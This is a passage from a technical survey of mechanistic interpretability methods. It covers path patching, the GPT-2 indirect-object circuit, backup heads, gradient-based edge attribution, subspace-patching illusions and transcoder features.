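The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys, the induction and duplicate-token heads affect the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues also patched the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect. This search picked out L4H11 from its effect on behaviour, and the 2026 map, which is based on weights, ranked the same head as the strongest K-composition writer into every induction head.

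When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads' contribution to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers then replaced the S-inhibition heads' whole outputs with outputs from altered sentences to separate a signal about the name from a signal about its position. Reversing only the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing only the position signal lowered it to −0.99, giving "John" a higher logit than "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore communicate mostly through the position signal.

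The complete circuit has 26 heads, including backup heads and two heads that make the right answer less likely. With every other head fixed at its average output, these 26 retained 87 percent of the logit difference. This test kept all the connections among the 26 heads, including any that the search had not identified, so it supports the choice of heads more than the choice of connections. It also left the MLP layers in place. The model could not do the task with all the MLP layers after the first removed, and the circuit does not explain what those layers contribute.

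### From one edge to a set of paths

Wang and colleagues patch one connection and check whether the model performs worse. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, instead list all the paths that supposedly matter, give every other path the counterfactual input, and check whether the output stays the same.

To do this they expand the network until each path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each adding to the stream, computes $f_1(f_0(x)+x)+f_0(x)+x$. The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path. If $f_1$ makes no use of what $f_0$ wrote, we should be able to change only the copy that passes through both layers:

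$$G_H(x_r,x_c) = f_1\big(f_0(x_c)+x_r\big)+f_0(x_r)+x_r$$

Here $x_r$ is the clean input and $x_c$ the counterfactual. Let $G$ be the original network and $\mathcal D$ a measure of the difference between two outputs, such as the absolute difference in loss. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\mathcal D\big(G(x_r),\,G_H(x_r,x_c)\big)}{\mathbb E\,\mathcal D\big(G(x_r),\,G(x_c)\big)}$$

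They tested the standard account of induction on a two-layer, attention-only model with one previous-token head and two induction heads. The first hypothesis kept only the textbook routes, in which the induction heads' keys depend on the previous-token head (K-composition), while their queries and values come directly from token embeddings. It explained 28.2 percent, where zero percent corresponds to feeding unrelated text to every path through the induction heads. Restricting only the keys and leaving queries and values intact raised this to 53.3 percent. K-composition therefore accounts for much of the effect, but the induction heads' keys also depend on other first-layer heads.

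Allowing more paths improved the fit. Letting the first-layer heads pass on information about the current token raised the proportion to 48.6 percent, and letting the match extend over three tokens raised it to 55.2 percent. The largest remaining errors were on names that had already appeared in the text. One of the induction heads also seemed to promote such tokens whatever came before them, and adding the paths for this second behaviour raised it to 73.5 percent. The textbook mechanism alone accounts for little more than a quarter of what these two heads do on ordinary text, though these results do not refute it.

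A high proportion explained shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the model may use other paths too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of the components explains all of the behaviour, even though the model also uses the others.

### The counterfactual, the direction and the metric

Patching detects only differences between the two inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", and the model continued them with a number 88.1 percent of the time. That rate fell to 82.5 percent when they added random noise to the input of head L5H6, but was 88.0 percent when they gave the head a different number. They suggest that the head helps to recognise that a number is present, information that noise destroys but a different number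 preserves. Both counterfactuals are valid, but an experimenter who used only the second would conclude that the head is irrelevant to the choice between a number and something else.

The result also depends on the direction of patching. Noising puts a counterfactual signal into a clean run, and denoising puts a clean signal into a counterfactual run. Suppose either of two heads can produce a logit difference of 3 on its own. Noising one head has no effect, since the other remains, while denoising one restores the full 3. If it takes both heads to produce that difference, noising one removes the full 3 and denoising one restores nothing.

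Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the two measurements differ by an interaction term. Let $Y(a,b)$ be the output when the component receives input $a$ and the rest of the model receives input $b$, with 1 for clean and 0 for counterfactual. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(1,1)-Y(0,1)}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(1,0)-Y(0,0)}_{\text{denoising}} + \text{interaction}$$

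The interaction is zero if the effects of the component and the rest of the model add, but in the indirect-object circuit they don't. Backup heads look unimportant under noising, and duplicate-token and previous-token heads look unimportant under denoising. Across all heads of GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell as low as 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched whole heads, but the same algebra applies to a single edge.

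The metric determines what counts as an effect. An edge that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally doesn't change the difference between them, although it may change the model's full output a lot. Averaging can also hide effects, because a patch that raises the loss on some sentences and lowers it on others may barely change the average. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the 87 percent figure for the indirect-object circuit has this weakness because it is based on a difference between averages. Cancellation can also be useful when it removes effects that aren't being studied. If half the questions in a set ask which of two animals is bigger and half ask which is smaller, a general preference for common words averages out, and the effects of the routes that carry facts about the animals remain.

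### Edges are few, paths are many

The 9,504 head pairs in GPT-2 small give 28,512 edges, few enough to patch one at a time. The number of edges grows with the square of a model's depth, as *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes.

The number of paths grows much faster. In each of the model's 12 layers, a path that runs only through heads can use one of 12 heads or skip the layer, so there are $13^{12}$ such paths, or about 23 trillion. At a thousand tests per second, testing them all would take more than 700 years. This count leaves out MLP layers and token positions and does not distinguish queries, keys and values.

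Researchers therefore usually test edges and join the important ones into a chain. Suppose that patching the edge from A to B changes the output, and so does patching the edge from B to C. Joining these edges assumes that B passes A's signal on to C, but B might use that signal for one purpose and send C something else. Wang and colleagues have some evidence that the position signal is passed on. When they replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent of the drop caused by altering the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 percent of that effect. The two stages of the circuit thus respond to the same property of the sentence, though the patches acted on whole heads and did not follow a single path.

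Most methods that patch an edge change every path that contains it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes Isolating Path Effects, a method by Brunello and colleagues that removes or replaces the effect of one complete path, from the embeddings to the logits. This tests a chain more closely, but researchers still have to choose which of the trillions of paths to try.

Even the choice of edges may not be unique. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models using ACDC, an automated search that deletes the edges with the smallest patching effects. Circuits found with rare and common tokens had different edges but worked on one another's inputs. Repeated searches on tokens of similar frequency also gave different edges. If two routes have the same effect, the search may keep either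 of them, so an edge's absence from a circuit is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. They also found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, rather than only the selected edges, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a claim about particular edges needs a test that keeps only those edges.

### Estimating the effect with gradients

Exact patching takes at least one new run of the model for every edge and pair of inputs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching, assumes that the metric $L$ changes in a straight line as the writer's output moves from its clean to its counterfactual value:

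$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i (o_i'-o_i)^\top\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{r}}$$

Here $x_i^{r}$ is the copy of the stream that enters the reader's chosen input, and the derivative comes from the clean run. The forward passes give the two outputs, and the backward pass gives the derivatives for every reader at once.

The estimate can be poor for an individual edge. Syed and colleagues compared estimated with exact effects on a small model that completes Python documentation and found an $R^2$ of 0.27. Judging by the fitted line, the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. For the edges they examined most closely, the metric changed steeply at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect. The estimates were more useful for ranking edges than for measuring the size of their effects, and on two of three tasks the ranking recovered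 the published circuit better than ACDC did.

The opposite error is more serious for a test of composition. Suppose an induction head divides its attention between two positions, and the correct one leads by 10 in attention logit. The attention weight on the correct position is 0.99995, and the slope of the softmax there is about 0.000045. If a patch lowers the lead by 12, the estimated loss of attention is about 0.0005. The true loss is 0.88, because the other position now leads by 2. An important edge can therefore get a score close to zero because the head's attention is so concentrated on one position. The estimate fails completely for a metric such as KL divergence, which measures how far the output distribution has moved from the clean one, because the metric is at its minimum on the clean run and its gradient there is zero.

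*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) proposed averaging the derivative over several blends of the clean and counterfactual inputs. In the example, averaging the slope over every lead from 10 down to −2 would give the exact answer. A real network blends all its activations at once and uses only a few steps, so the result is still approximate. Even so, this version has the best average score on the benchmark *MIB* (2025). Its scores can also be unstable. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the indirect-object data and found that 9.1 percent of GPT-2's edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some resamples and negative in others. For those edges, the method doesn't show whether the connection helps or hurts.

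Syed and colleagues recommend using gradients to discard most edges, then testing the rest with exact patching. This saves much computation, but it cannot recover an edge that the first stage discarded because its gradient was near zero.

### Backup heads and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote "Mary" to the output. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. They suggested, but did not test, that the model tolerates such losses because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

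This response, called self-repair, can hide a real connection. In step 4 of path patching, all the components after the reader recompute their outputs, so a backup can compensate for the damage before it reaches the logits. Direct connections to the logits don't have this problem, because step 3 freezes the other heads, so the backups cannot respond. This is why each name mover showed a large direct effect even though the model could still do the task without all three. For an earlier reader, an unchanged logit difference could mean either that the reader didn't use the signal or that a later head compensated. Measuring the reader's own output distinguishes the two.

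*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the compensation on its own set of sentences. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups' increased output therefore caused part of the compensation.

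A perfectly dormant backup has no effect when an experimenter removes it alone. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on single components in the intact model can always distinguish such a head from an irrelevant one. Their method therefore compares the effect of removing a head $u$ before and after removing a chosen set $S$:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal E\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal E\big(z_\emptyset-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

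Here $z_M$ is the vector of logits after removing the components in $M$, and $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change in logits by its effect on the output probabilities. A head that matters equally with or without $S$ gets a score of zero, while a backup gets a high score because it matters much more once $S$ is removed.

With the three name movers as $S$, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. In a convincing control experiment, Gong and colleagues removed sets of three other heads at similar depth whose removal did similar damage. The figure fell to about 40 percent, so the score does not just pick out heads that react to any disturbance. The score also does not depend on layer normalisation, which can amplify the remaining signals when a head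 is removed. Holding the normalisation factors at their original values raised the figure to 98.3 percent.

The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. The scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve further cases, which covered four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. The method also requires the experimenter to know which components to remove first. It ranks whole heads, so to find a connection that takes over from another, an experimenter would have to cut the first connection and then remeasure how much each of the others matters.

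## Can the subspace that carries the signal be isolated?

An attention head in GPT-2 small writes in up to 64 dimensions, but a signal such as "avoid the first name" needs only one. Path patching normally replaces everything the writer adds to the stream, so a positive result doesn't show which of those dimensions the reader uses. To find out, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, first examined the weights and then changed single directions in the running model.

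### Scoring one component at a time

The singular value decomposition splits a head's OV matrix into 64 components. Each reads the stream along one direction and writes along one, $a_\ell$, with its own gain, or singular value. Merullo and colleagues compute the composition score with a single component in place of the whole OV matrix. With $v_k$ for the reader's input directions, and $p_k$ and $q_\ell$ for the reader's and writer's shares of squared gain as before,

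$$C_\ell^2 = \sum_k p_k\,(v_k^\top a_\ell)^2, \qquad C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\,C_\ell^2$$

The head's squared score is thus an average over its components, and scoring them one at a time undoes the averaging.

In the earlier example, two heads of rank 64 with equal gains shared exactly one direction, and the whole-head score was 0.0388 against a chance level of 0.0361. (With exactly equal gains the decomposition is not unique, so we assume the gains differ very slightly.) The aligned component alone has a squared score of 1/64, so it scores 0.125, while each of the other 63 components scores about 0.036, which is the chance level. The connection is now about 65 standard deviations above chance, up from 7.8 for the whole head. If we also decompose the reader's QK matrix in the same way, the matching pair of components scores 1.

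Merullo and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, where researchers had already traced by hand which heads interact in the indirect-object circuit. Scores for components reliably separated those pairs of heads from random ones, but scores for whole matrices did not. Component 2 of the S-inhibition head L8H6 (counting components from zero) connects to the queries of the name mover L9H9 with a score five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. A single component also dominates in the other S-inhibition heads. Two components of the duplicate-token head L3H0 stand out in its connection to the S-inhibition heads' values. For the third kind of composition, no component stood out in the connection from the previous-token head L4H11 to the keys of the induction head L5H5.

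To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value at a time to zero. They measured the inhibition score, which is L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the highest-scoring component of one S-inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent, although removing the one in L7H3 had little effect. These effects are modest, but each comes from removing one of 64 components in one of four heads that send the signal.

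A second experiment shows more clearly that the composition score identifies the right directions. Keeping only the highest-scoring component in each S-inhibition head gave an inhibition score of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping only the component with the largest gain gave 0.04, so the direction in which a head writes most strongly is not the one that carries this signal.

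However, Merullo and colleagues found that the strongest connection into L9H9's queries comes from component 0 of L8H3, which the earlier circuit does not include. Removing the component changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01. They suggest that it marks plausible continuations of the text, since L8H3 attends from "eating" to "pork" much more than from "drinking" to "pork". Adding a large multiple of the component's output direction to the stream raised L9H9's average attention from 9 to 12 percent on the tokens L8H3 had picked out, but the effect varied between examples.

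### Narrow and broad channels

Wang mapped composition using whole-matrix scores, without splitting any head into components, and found that L4H11 ranks first among K-composition writers into all five induction heads. This result seems inconsistent with the noise in such scores.

However, the two results concern different connections. Merullo and colleagues illustrate the noise with connections into and out of an S-inhibition head, which use V- and Q-composition. For the one K-composition pair they examined, splitting the head did not help. Changing the worked example shows how both results could be right. Suppose the two heads share all 64 directions instead of one. Every component then scores 0.125, and so does the whole head. That score is far above chance for the whole matrix, but no component stands out, so a search for outliers among the components would find none.

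This pattern also fits how much information the heads have to send. The position signal in the indirect-object task has two values, so one dimension is enough. A previous-token head has to convey which of roughly 50,000 tokens came before, which probably takes many. If that explanation is right, the excess in L4H11's score should be spread over many of its components, which is easy to check from the weights. Neither way of scoring can replace the other, because averaging over a head hides narrow channels and looking for outliers misses broad ones.

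### Moving the signal by hand

Since a single component writes along a line, an experimenter can replace a head's entire output with $\alpha a_\ell$ and vary the number $\alpha$. Merullo and colleagues did this on 200 sentences, half with the repeated name first and half with it second. Moving the output one way along component 1 of L8H10 made L9H9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made L9H9 avoid the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. The substituted vector contains nothing about the sentence, so the component must convey a position rather than a name. This agrees with the path patching results. Neither random heads nor component 0 of L8H3 had the effect.

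The weakness of this experiment is that the experimenter may choose a value of $\alpha$ that the head never produces on real text. Merullo and colleagues therefore also swapped the values in the channel between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. The swap removed, on average, 97.5 percent of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" and made the model choose the wrong name in 35 percent of cases.

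They then used the channel on a task outside the original circuit. The model reads a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one object missing, and has to name the missing one. GPT-2 small gets worse as the list gets longer and tends to choose the last object. With more than two objects, varying one component could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last object. Varying one component in each of three S-inhibition heads gave a three-dimensional space in which each position on the list had its own region. With nine or ten objects, the regions were small and began to break up. Merullo and colleagues think this limits how long a list the model can handle.

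Setting the three components to suitable values raised accuracy on three objects from 64 to 86 percent. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51 percent, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. The experimenters chose these values using the position of the correct answer, so the improvement shows that the channel can direct the model to an item on the list. It does not show that the model could have found the item by itself, or that a lack of space in the channel causes its errors.

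### Deleting two directions from every layer

Wang uses the weights to look for directions that many heads share, instead of a channel between two particular heads. He adds up the squared composition scores between a direction $v$ and every matrix $X$ through which a head, the embedding or the unembedding touches the stream:

$$v^\top S\,v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

The leading eigenvectors of $S$ are the directions with the largest totals. From the first ten, Wang selects the two whose connection to position is strongest relative to their connection to token identity, because induction depends on position. For GPT-2, he makes this comparison using the model's matrix of position vectors. The Pythia models have no such matrix, so he estimates one from their average activations on random tokens, which means that the selection for these models uses activations as well as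 weights.

Let the columns of $V$ be the two directions. Wang deletes them by replacing the stream $x$ with $x - VV^\top x$ at the input of every layer and before the final logits. He compares this with deleting four other pairs of directions: the two along which activations vary most (activation PCA), the two coordinates with the largest activations (outlier dimensions), the two main directions of the position matrix (positional PCA), and random pairs. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of the gain on repeated random tokens that the deletion removed, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

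| Deleted pair | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Pythia-160m | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's pair | 92.3 / 1.6 | 82.5 / 3.4 | 81.8 / 1.3 | 95.8 / 8.1 | 85.9 / 9.7 | 89.5 / 8.6 |
| Activation PCA | 87.4 / 7.0 | 88.5 / 7.7 | 86.6 / 3.4 | 42.0 / 3.8 | 78.0 / 7.2 | 84.5 / 8.2 |
| Outlier dimensions | 57.5 / 4.2 | 71.2 / 5.1 | −19.0 / 1.8 | 35.4 / 2.4 | 83.5 / 6.9 | 36.5 / 8.4 |
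| Positional PCA | 31.3 / 0.4 | 2.3 / 0.1 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 32.1 / 4.2 | 87.9 / 6.5 | 68.1 / 9.3 |
| Random | 0.2 / 0.1 | 1.3 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.0 |

Wang's pair removes between 82 and 96 percent of the gain in all six models, and no other pair does as well across all of them. In three models, another pair removes slightly more. Activation PCA does so in GPT-2 medium and large, but it damages ordinary text more than Wang's pair does. Positional PCA does so in Pythia-2.8B, with less damage to ordinary text.

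The Pythia results are hard to interpret because the models also get much worse at predicting ordinary text. A uniform guess among 50,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.8 nats, so models whose loss has risen by 8 to 10 nats can hardly predict text at all. Wang shows that the loss on the repeated block rises to the level of the first block, which means copying has stopped. But copying would also stop in a model that had lost most of its other abilities.

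The evidence for a subspace specific to induction is better in GPT-2 small and large, where the loss on text rose by 1.6 and 1.3 nats. Even a rise of 1.3 nats divides the typical probability of the correct next token by 3.7. Freezing the community of thirty heads did about as much damage to induction in GPT-2 small but raised the loss on text by only 0.51 nats. Deleting a direction at every layer also removes it for every component that writes to it or reads from it, so the experiment identifies directions that the model needs but not a channel from one component to another.

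### When a patch opens an unused route

Deleting a subspace can make it look important because so much else depends on it. Patching a subspace can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch can change the output exactly as expected while acting through a route that the model does not normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$. It has three hidden units with the values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and its output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so the output is $2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$. The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. To patch a direction $v$ of length 1, we replace only the part of $h$ that lies along it with the corresponding part of the other input's vector, $h'$:

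$$\tilde h = h + \big(v^\top h' - v^\top h\big)\,v$$

Take $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, so that $h = (1,0,1)$ and $h' = (5,0,5)$. Patching the third unit gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Patching the first unit alone or the second alone leaves the output at 1. Now patch the direction halfway between them, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The difference between the two inputs along $v$ is $4/\sqrt2$, all of it from the first unit. But the patch adds this difference along the whole of $v$, so half of the change goes into the second unit:

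$$\tilde h = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad 2\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 1 = 5$$

The output is again 5, although the unit that carries the signal still has its old value. The direction combines a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs, with a dormant part, which can change the output. Patching either part alone has no effect.

An MLP layer allows many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, its output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the stream. Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal of the indirect-object task in the MLP of layer 8. This MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. They used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in a chosen way when patched. They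 swapped activations between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. They repeated the search in the residual stream after layer 8, where they also tested the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, calculated from a gradient.

The table gives the average percentage of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" that each patch removed. On average, the two names have equal logits at 100 percent, and "John" has the higher logit above that.

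| Direction | Whole direction | Readable part only | Unreadable part only | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in the MLP | 46.7 | 13.5 | 0 | −8 |
| Learned in the stream | 140.7 | 127.5 | 13.9 | 123.6 |
| Gradient in the stream | 111.5 | 106.5 | 2.2 | 123.6 |

In the MLP, the "readable" part is the part that the output matrix does not cancel. In the residual stream, every direction affects some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted as readable only the 192 dimensions that the queries of the three name movers take as input.

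The direction in the MLP behaves like the one in the toy network. It loses most of its effect when the part that cannot affect anything is removed, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues could even find a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random matrices, so the method can find a position signal that training did not put there. The directions in the residual stream, by contrast, keep nearly all their effect when the part that cannot affect anything is removed.

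### Is it an illusion?

Several of the researchers who wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) had helped develop distributed alignment search. The reply first criticizes the test that separates readable from unreadable parts. In the toy network, the readable part of the third unit's direction, $(0,0,1)$, is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20 percent of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the one unit that everyone agrees carries the signal.

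This result depends on the length of the vector. The readable part has a length of 0.45, while a patch along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but in this network rescaling removes the problem, and the output becomes 5. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the output weights read only one direction of the hidden layer, so the readable parts of the two directions become the same vector once we rescale them. We can therefore use the toy network to explain how the false positive arises, but not to show that the test detects it. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions.

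Wu and colleagues also doubt that the direction in the MLP shows anything. Patching it removed 46.7 percent of the logit difference but changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 percent of cases. They note that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference without changing the model's choice. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference because several components usually contribute to one signal, and three with effects of this size would together change the answer. The logit difference can reveal a partial contribution, but we also need to measure how often the choice changes to tell whether the behaviour depends on that contribution.

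The objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned directions that made a larger model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it may only produce the other answer. The objection does not apply to the indirect-object results, which they tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

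The remaining disagreement is about what to call the effect. Wu and colleagues consider it a real fact about how networks distribute information over many units, since activations have no reason to vary only in directions that the next layer reads. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP might contain two position signals that normally cancel, but they think this unlikely because the same argument would put such a pair in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. We do not have to settle this to assess a claim about communication. In the toy network, the second unit is zero on every input until someone intervenes. The patch shows that a route through this unit could carry the signal, but the network does not use that route. The two groups agree about GPT-2 itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the stream after layer 8 changed the answer as intended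 in about 70 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the MLP.

### Checking a proposed channel

An experimenter who has found a subspace with a large effect should patch it in the residual stream if possible, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through the stream, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP layer. The experimenter should then split the subspace into the part that the intended downstream component reads and the part that does not affect it. The first part should produce most of the effect, and it should differ between the two inputs even without patching. Patching the whole activation is a useful comparison. If patching the subspace has the effect but patching the whole activation does not, the subspace must rely either on a dormant pathway or on signals that normally cancel. A subspace learned from examples needs to be tested on new ones.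 Running the same search in a layer with random weights shows how large an effect the learning procedure can find when the layer contains no learned signal.

None of this shows where the signal comes from. Makelov and colleagues checked separately that the S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction in the stream. They also found that this direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most changes the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. These checks connect the subspace to the heads that write to it and the heads that read from it.

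The channels of Merullo and colleagues have an advantage here because they come from the weights of the component that writes the signal. Replacing a component's activation with its value on another sentence adds only what the component writes on that sentence. This cannot move variation from a disconnected direction into a dormant one, although it can still expose an effect that another component normally cancels. In reply to the worry about illusions, Merullo and colleagues compare their 97.5 percent with the −8 percent in the table above. The −8 percent comes from patching an entire MLP layer, so it is a poor control for patching a few directions. The random heads in their steering experiment are a better control.

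### Do channels respect the boundaries of heads?

All these tests depend on the assumption that a single head is the right writer to examine. Wu and colleagues trained a separate direction for each head in layer 8, and no single direction changed the model's answer. L8H6 and L8H10 together changed it in less than 20 percent of cases, compared with about 48 percent for the output of the whole attention layer. This does not contradict Merullo and colleagues, who redirected L9H9's attention through L8H10 alone, because they could make the signal as large as they liked and they measured attention rather than the final answer. A single head can evidently drive the channel if its signal is made large enough, but on ordinary inputs the signal that changes the answer comes from several heads together.

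The singular value decomposition also imposes its own structure, because its output directions are always perpendicular. Suppose a head writes two features with equal gain along directions 72 degrees apart, as in the pentagon of the superposition example, and reads them from perpendicular directions. The decomposition then returns the sum and the difference of the two writing directions, neither of which is a feature. A reader that picks up only the first feature has a squared cosine of 0.65 with one component and 0.35 with the other, so a single channel looks like two partial ones.

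Parameter decomposition chooses the pieces by what the model does with them, including its nonlinear steps, while the singular value decomposition depends only on the size of each matrix's response. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but these need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Training selects pieces that add up to the original weights, while keeping the number the model needs on any one text as small as possible. The output must stay nearly the same when the unneeded pieces are partly or wholly removed, even in the most damaging combinations an adversarial search finds.

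In the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model studied, the pieces of the attention matrices typically span several heads. The previous-token behaviour described earlier, for example, is spread across heads that use non-overlapping subspaces on the OV side. A composition score for any one of these heads would miss part of what the layer passes on about the previous token. On the QK side, attention patterns come from interactions between particular pairs of pieces. One query piece is active on some forms of "to be" and interacts with two key pieces. With the first, it detects "it" followed by such a verb. Its pairing with the second has a largely overlapping role, and the OV weights do similar things with both pairings, so removing only one might change little.

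Such a piece can be a better unit for a channel than a head, but it is still a choice of unit, and results from a small model are weak evidence that the same choice works in a large one. Requiring that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination is also stricter than the tests behind the head-level channels, which removed or altered a few components chosen in advance. This requirement helps identify which pieces the model needs on a text. To claim that one piece sends a signal to another, an experimenter still has to patch the connection between them.

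## How does a cross-layer transcoder represent communication between layers?

An attention head is an awkward unit for describing communication, because one signal may use a single direction of the head's output while another spans several heads. MLP neurons are also awkward, because many respond to several unrelated things and a single property of the text usually activates many neurons. A transcoder replaces the neurons with a larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active on any token. If each feature corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, an edge between two features is a claim that a person can understand and test.

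Researchers were already finding features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a vector of activations from a few features. These features describe what the residual stream contains, but not how an MLP layer computed it. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature before an MLP layer that responds to Polish surnames. Patching this feature on one text may show that it activates another feature after the layer, but not whether English surnames would activate the second feature too, or whether Polish surnames do so on other texts. The effect passes through many neurons, and how strongly each one responds depends on the rest of the input.

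### A transcoder for one layer

A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Like the MLP layer, it has one hidden layer, but a much wider one:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the stream vector that enters the MLP layer, and $z_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$. The feature reads along its encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and writes along its decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimises

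$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - T(x)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i(x)$$

The first term penalises inaccurate predictions and the second penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero.

As with a pair of neurons, the virtual weight from feature $i$ to a feature $k$ in a later layer is a dot product, $d_i\cdot e_k$. At the same token position, feature $k$ receives $z_i\,(d_i\cdot e_k)$ directly from feature $i$, and only $z_i$ depends on the text. Taking the dot product of $e_k$ with each token's embedding shows which tokens would directly activate feature $k$. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests, without examining any text that activates it, that the feature represents Polish surnames.

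Transcoder features seem no harder to understand than those of sparse autoencoders. When Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, they found 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable.

### One encoder and many decoders

Transcoders trained separately on each layer can find the same feature repeatedly. One reason, according to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), may be that two neighbouring MLP layers read nearly the same stream and both add to it, so they can act almost like two halves of a single wider layer. In a model with many layers, a feature that takes one step to compute may be computed partly by neurons in layer 5 and partly by neurons in layer 6. This is superposition across layers, and separate transcoders would describe the two parts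 as two features.

Repeated features can also arise when one layer computes a feature and later layers strengthen it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models. Normalisation divides by this norm, so an early signal fades relative to the rest unless later layers write it again.

It is hard to tell from activations whether a feature is in superposition across layers or is created by one layer and amplified by the next. Lindsey and colleagues learned features for all layers of an 18-layer model at once. Most features were strongest in one layer, and many faded gradually in the surrounding layers. Superposition across layers would produce this pattern, but they acknowledge that amplification would too.

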